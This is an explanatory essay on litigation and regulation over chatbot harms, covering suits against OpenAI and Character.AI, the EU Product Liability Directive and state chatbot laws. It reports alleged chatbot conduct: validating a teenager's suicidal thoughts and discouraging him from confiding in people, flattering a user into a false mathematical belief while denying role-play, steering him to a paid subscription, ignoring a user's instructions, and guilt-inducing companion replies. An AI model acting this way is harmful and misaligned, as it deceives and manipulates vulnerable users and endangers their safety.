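The private suits mostly involve severe injury. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated their son's suicidal thoughts, helped with his plans and encouraged him to confide in it rather than in people who might have intervened. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and he had broken OpenAI's terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and getting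 around its safeguards.

California has since grouped many such cases into one coordinated proceeding, where a single judge can manage their shared work while each family keeps its own claim. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already helped file a dozen complaints, filed four more in October 2026 and expects them to join the proceeding.

Some of the plaintiffs are adults who began by using ChatGPT as a tool. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) on behalf of Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur in his late forties, alleges that ChatGPT changed without warning after he had used it to draft emails for nearly two years. Tech Justice Law Project also represents Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional.

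Florida's complaint retells how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern cryptography. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him that it was not. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the conversations found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. It also told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one at once. If this account is accurate, a false belief led directly to a sale. That would not show that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to sell subscriptions this way, and $20 a month is trivial compared with the company's potential legal liability.

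Brooks both overtrusted ChatGPT and, by his account, spent weeks absorbed in it. Rita Chesterton's suit concerns dependence more directly. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, Chesterton began asking ChatGPT about autism after a therapist's suggestion, and was soon talking to it day and night about work, relationships and childhood memories. The complaint alleges that Chesterton repeatedly asked it to stop ending its replies with follow-up questions, but it kept starting again. This allegation is easier to test than most claims about manipulative design, because anyone can give ChatGPT the same instruction and count the replies until it asks another follow-up question.

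### OpenAI's defences and the Character.AI settlement

In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one. If ChatGPT is a service instead, people it injures will generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also denied liability for the criminal use of factual information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

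A lawsuit against Character.AI produced the first important ruling on these questions. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

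In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death. Later plaintiffs can cite the ruling, but it doesn't establish that Character.AI did anything wrong. Before the settlement, the company had stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though adults still could.

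That January, Kentucky also sued Character.AI's developer. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the state's outside law firm had helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media. The October suits follow a similar pattern. States use general consumer law against a whole product and leave individual injuries to private plaintiffs.

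### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, software, including AI, counts as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Developers there will soon find it much harder to argue otherwise. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless.

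The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows it is likely, and the company then has to rebut that presumption. Companies can't use their contracts to exclude or limit this liability, so the low liability caps in their terms of use would not apply.

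However, the directive covers only certain losses. The table applies its categories to some examples.

| Loss | Within the directive? |
|---|---|
| Hospital treatment after following advice to take a dangerous dose | Yes, if the faulty advice counts as a defect |
| A medically recognised mental illness | Yes |
| Family photographs that an AI agent deletes | Yes |
| A company's customer records that the same agent deletes | No, because the data are for professional use |
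| A fine after wrong tax advice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Loneliness or lost skill without a recognised illness | No |
| An insurer's bills for answering baseless court filings | No, because the loss is financial and the insurer is not an individual |

The directive therefore doesn't cover most of the losses from false citations and wasteful coding agents. National law may still cover some of them, but the claimant would usually have to show fault or a breach of contract. The European Commission proposed another law that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

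Even the first row of the table is uncertain, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, which had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

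An AI company could argue that a wrong dose is also just information. The injured person could reply that software generated the dose, whereas a columnist wrote the horseradish tip, and that the new law covers software. The injured person's argument seems stronger when the error comes from a fault that affects many users, such as a model that habitually agrees with whatever dose they suggest. The directive clearly makes AI developers liable for some injuries, but until a court decides, it is uncertain whether it covers those caused by wrong information, the most common way an assistant could injure someone.

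### Chatbot laws and whom they protect

Unlike lawsuits, which can penalise a design after it has hurt someone, statutes can require a different design in advance. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, says that American states introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026 and that 16 states had passed such laws by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors, partly because a White House order that discourages state regulation of AI makes an exception for child safety.

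JCOTS thinks it makes little sense for policy to separate companion apps from general assistants that people use for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. Yet many legislatures have written that distinction, or one between adults and children, into law. The table compares the main approaches.

| Measure | What it regulates | What it does for adults who use a general assistant |
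|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure that a companion chatbot is AI, suicide safeguards, and extra protection for minors | May apply if the assistant can sustain a relationship, but does not address wrong answers |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Disclosure and safeguards, plus a ban on manipulative engagement with minors | Leaves out the ban on manipulation |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Services that imitate a personality and engage users emotionally | Protects against induced dependence but not ordinary errors |
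| The EU's Digital Fairness proposal | Manipulative and addictive design in consumer services | Could apply broadly, depending on the final text |
| State deception laws | False or misleading claims by sellers | Applies directly, if the seller's claims misled them |

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but it may well cover ChatGPT, which people also use in other ways. Operators must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

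As introduced in January 2025, the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or encouraging more engagement, use or replies. Legislators removed that clause, which addressed the business incentive most directly, before they passed the bill. The remaining provisions mainly require warnings and safeguards that operators can add without changing the product's design.

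The clause had problems, though. A tutor who asks a student to try the next exercise encourages another reply, and an assistant that becomes more accurate encourages more use. The clause might also have failed to cover ChatGPT's April 2025 update, because a rule about what chatbots say to users might not apply to a company's choice between models.

Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is more specific. It targets techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, including excessive praise meant to create attachment and displays of distress when the user tries to leave. This wording clearly covers the companion reply "Please don't leave, I need you!" but fits the more effective "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" less well. This part of the law does not protect adults from either reply.

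China's rules go further in covering adults. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave the conversation. The final measures took effect in July 2026. A ban on design goals addresses the business incentive more directly than a ban on particular phrases, but a company can deny having had the goal. Training a model on user behaviour, as Chai did, could also create dependence that nobody intended.

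The European Commission scheduled its Digital Fairness proposal for late 2026, after consulting the public on deceptive interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalization. The proposal concerns consumer services in general, so it could cover an adult who uses ChatGPT for shopping or advice. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve it before it became law.

The chatbot-specific rules address the dangers of excessive use and emotional attachment. None of them requires an assistant to be well calibrated or to tell users which of its answers to check. Like ChatGPT's own break reminders, they do little about a wrong answer in a short session.

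### Free speech and paternalism

American laws that restrict what a chatbot may say are the most likely to face a free speech challenge. Washington's rule on excessive praise depends on the content of a reply, so a court might treat it as a restriction on speech. JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content, but the two are hard to separate in the case of flattery, because the harmful feature is the model's agreement with the user. Requirements to disclose simple facts are probably safer. Legal action against misleading advertising is safer still, because the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims.

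Paternalism is a more serious objection when the user is an adult. Many people liked GPT-4o's warmth and asked OpenAI to bring it back, and a person with few friends may reasonably prefer a companion chatbot to an evening alone. Altman has said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to choose, a remark that Iowa's attorney general quoted when announcing the state's suit (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

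But that argument assumes that users know what they are choosing. People in the quarrel experiments rated flattering and critical advice as equally objective, which means many of them had not knowingly chosen flattery. One of JCOTS's principles suggests a compromise in which the law sets protective defaults that people can change. The default assistant could be candid, and users could switch with one click to a warmer or more agreeable one. This would restrict adults very little and give companies a better idea of how many people want agreement. The argument has no force when the harm falls on a third party, such as a friend or an insurer, because a user's freedom to enjoy flattery doesn't include a right to impose the consequences on others.

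### Proving cause

JCOTS found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but considers the documented cases serious enough to justify legislation. In a lawsuit over one person's injury, civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused it. Under that test, a company can escape liability for harm it caused or be held liable for harm it did not cause.

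Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100,000 people would have a mental health crisis in a given year without using a chatbot, and that 14 of every 100,000 similar people who use one heavily do. The chatbot has caused four of the 14 crises, so the chance that it caused any one of them is about 29%. If the plaintiffs had only these statistics, all 14 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the four crises it caused. If 24 heavy users had crises instead of 14, the chance would be 58%. All 24 could then win, and the company would also pay for the ten crises that would have happened anyway.

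Besides statistics, real plaintiffs have saved conversations, which can show whether a model discouraged someone from seeking help or repeated a delusion back to them. This is much better evidence than a lawyer would have about the effect of a television programme, for example, but it still can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. State deception suits avoid this problem if courts accept that the state need not prove injury. Statutes that require a safeguard whether or not anyone has been hurt also avoid it.

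### Enforcement and hidden tests

*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that no law exempts AI and that consumer protection law already applies to it. But violations can be hard to detect. A regulator can easily check whether an app displays a reminder every three hours, but can't see from outside whether a company released the more flattering of two models because users came back to it more often.

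In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Character.AI's developer and Google's parent, to explain how they monetize user engagement and test for harm, and what they tell users about the risks. The inquiry concerns chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. But OpenAI, xAI and Google also sell general assistants, so their answers could show how far the same measures of engagement shape products for adults. The commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, which lets it collect information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders do not themselves require any company to change its product.

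A modest extension would require large developers to keep the results of the tests they use to choose between models, and to give regulators access to them. The most useful records would cover cases in which the version that brought more people back also scored worse on accuracy or sycophancy. Such a rule would not limit what a chatbot may say or how long an adult may talk to it. It would cost OpenAI little, because the company already runs A/B tests and has promised to test for sycophancy.
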